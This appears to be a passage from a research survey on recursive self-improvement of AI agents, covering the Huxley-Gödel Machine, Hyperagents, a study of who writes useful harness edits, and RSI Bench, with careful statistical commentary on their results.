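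Average gains can hide losses on individual runs. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) follows agents through ordered tasks in a simulated market. The leading methods had larger average gains but suffered severe losses on a minority of runs. Extra search did not consistently help.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A loop that keeps many versions of an agent has to choose which one to edit next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argued that in the Darwin Gödel Machine a better coding score also indicates that an agent is better at improving itself, because editing an agent's code is a coding task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) questioned this. The descendants of a weaker agent may end up much better than those of a high-scoring one.

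They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. The clade-metaproductivity of agent a is the expected quality of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a],

where U is an agent's true success rate. Nobody can know this during the search, so the system estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

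estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade/(successes + failures in the clade).

Suppose one agent solved 5 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 2 of 10 each. Its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, solved 9 of 30, so its estimate is 30%. Another agent solved only 4 of 10, but its two children solved 7 of 10 each, so its estimate is 18 of 30, or 60%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually edit the second agent. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on its clade's results, then edits the agent with the highest draw. Agents with few results have wider distributions, so they are still sometimes chosen.

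Wang, Piękos and colleagues ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. After each search finished, they calculated the correlation between the measure the system used to choose each agent and the best score later achieved by any of that agent's descendants. The weighted correlations give more influence to agents with more test results.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
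|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

To avoid circularity, the researchers removed the branch containing the best descendant before calculating the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate. The estimate still correlated more strongly with later success than a single agent's score did, although its unweighted lead on SWE-bench Verified is small. Part of the advantage comes from the estimate using more data. A single agent's score is based on few tests, and the resulting noise would weaken the correlation even if true coding ability predicted descendants' success perfectly. The correlations also come from three different searches.

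The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead in final performance was small. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it rose from 40.0% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA, which broke down partway through. On Polyglot, all three started from 20.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1% and SICA 25.4%. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks on SWE-bench Verified and, judging by the percentages, about two on Polyglot. The difference in processor time was much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385, partly because it can test and edit several agents at once.

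A longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from the related SWE-bench Lite that were not used in the search, the final agent scored 40.1%, against 34.8% for the starting agent. The difference is 11 tasks, or about 1.5 standard deviations if 26% of results change between runs. This suggests a real improvement but does not establish one.

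Clade-metaproductivity is useful for guiding a search, but it mixes an agent's skill at improving agents with the quality of the code its descendants inherit. A good agent can have good descendants even if an unchanged improver writes every edit. To separate skill from inheritance, an experiment must give different improvers the same starting agent.

### Making the improver editable

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The system otherwise works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the step that decides what to change is fixed and designed for coding.

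The researchers first ran the system for 100 rounds on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They then moved the resulting hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Here they froze the meta agent and measured imp@50, the gain in test score from the starting task agent to the best agent found in 50 rounds. They ran each combination five times and report medians.

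| Task agent at the start | Frozen meta agent | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| From the earlier run | Original | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Original | From the earlier run | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| From the earlier run | From the earlier run | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Comparing the first and third rows provides the frozen-improver test. They use the same starting task agent and number of rounds, but the later meta agent produced much better graders. The researchers also adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to the first two tasks, but its agents gained nothing on mathematics grading.

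This is good evidence that the meta agent had become better at improving task agents, but the size of the gain is misleading. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. A meta agent that corrects the format can therefore raise the score sharply without making the model any better at judging mathematics. The interval in the second row suggests such a jump, since at least one run with the original meta agent reached 0.56 or more while the median was 0.10. The test would be more informative if the starting agent already gave valid answers.

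The new task also resembles one of the old ones, since predicting whether a paper was accepted and grading a proof both require reading a document and returning a label from a short list. The later meta agent may have learned how to build that kind of judge as well as how to improve agents in general. A frozen-knowledge control could help separate these two kinds of learning.

Some of the meta agents' additions were clearly general. One agent wrote a tracker that recorded every version's score and checked whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another kept notes on why edits had failed. After one prompt change made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, the agent noted that the previous fix had gone too far, and its next edit added stricter grounds for rejection. Score tracking and notes are sensible for any improver, but an engineer could have supplied them at the start.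 Nobody compared the evolved meta agent with a fixed one that had both from the beginning.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then let the meta agents continue editing themselves during 200 rounds of mathematics grading. Hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and a system that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier learning seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score. The time saved is modest once the original 100 rounds are included, unless the improved meta agent also helps with several new tasks.

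Another run avoided the formatting problem by starting with ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people. Test accuracy rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. But the researchers did not repeat this run with the original meta agent, so we cannot tell from the gain whether the later meta agent was better at making improvements. They acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

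### Writing good edits and using them

An agent that becomes better at its tasks may not become better at writing edits. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the two abilities separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. They kept three task-solving agents fixed and had seven models write skills, prompts or memories for them. They also kept the writers fixed and varied the model that used the edits.

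The choice of model to write the skills made little difference. On each of the three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one SkillsBench task, these two models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill enabled the same agent to succeed.

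Those two writers differ by about four successes across three agents, apparently with 86 tasks per agent. That difference is too small to show that the small model was better, and an equally small advantage for stronger models would also be hard to detect. The result does make it unlikely that stronger models wrote much better edits in this setting.

The gain depended far more on the model using the edits than on the model writing them. The table gives each model's pass rate, in percent, before any edits and with edits from the best of three writers. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools.

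| Model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 | 25.0 → 29.3 | 4.7 → 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 | 28.0 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 5.8 → 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 24.4 → 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 61.0 → 64.6 | 25.6 → 31.4 |

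Lin, Wu and colleagues conclude that moderately capable models benefit most and weak ones benefit little. The results on MCP-Atlas fit this conclusion, and those on SWE-bench Verified mostly do, but on SkillsBench the weakest model gained as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Taking the best of three writers makes every gain look somewhat larger, which matters most for gains of two or three points.

The run records show that a good edit can fail to help because the model doesn't load the edited skill or doesn't follow it. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Qwen loaded one, a model acting as judge found that it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. In one case, Qwen treated a procedure as a finished script and gave up when the first attempt failed instead of trying the listed alternatives.

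If stronger models write no better edits, then an agent's progress on its tasks will not by itself speed up later rounds. But Evo-Bench suggests that stronger models can write better edits. Its final scores ranged from 35.9 to 46.3 depending on the editing model, a much wider range than 3.1 points. The models in Evo-Bench could rewrite the whole harness and had to build working search tools, whereas Lin, Wu and colleagues allowed edits only to skills, prompts and memories. The editing model's ability probably matters more when the edits require substantial programming.

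### Can agents improve AI systems?

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published by Scale AI's research group on 2 December, addresses the broader question of whether AI agents can improve the process that produces AI models. The benchmark has 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research and development, such as choosing training data, designing model architectures and making models run more efficiently. An agent receives a working baseline and up to 12 hours of computation on an H100, a processor used for training AI models. It can run experiments and check a validation score as often as it likes, but a hidden test determines the result.

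The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that the agent closes:

score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline)/(best possible result − baseline).

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 remaining points, for a score of 71. A submission worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 13 models tested, closing 29.7% of the gap on average over three attempts at each task, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

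Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The scores show that agents have much to learn about this kind of research. However, they are measured against a theoretical limit, such as 100% accuracy, which may be out of reach for anyone with the same amount of computation, so a score of 29.7% does not mean that agents found 29.7% of the achievable improvements. Yi and Gosai do not give scores for human researchers on the same tasks.

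RSI Bench also differs from the loops in this report. Each attempt starts afresh with the same harness, and the agent edits a training method or another model's code rather than its own, so a new model could double the score without having edited itself.
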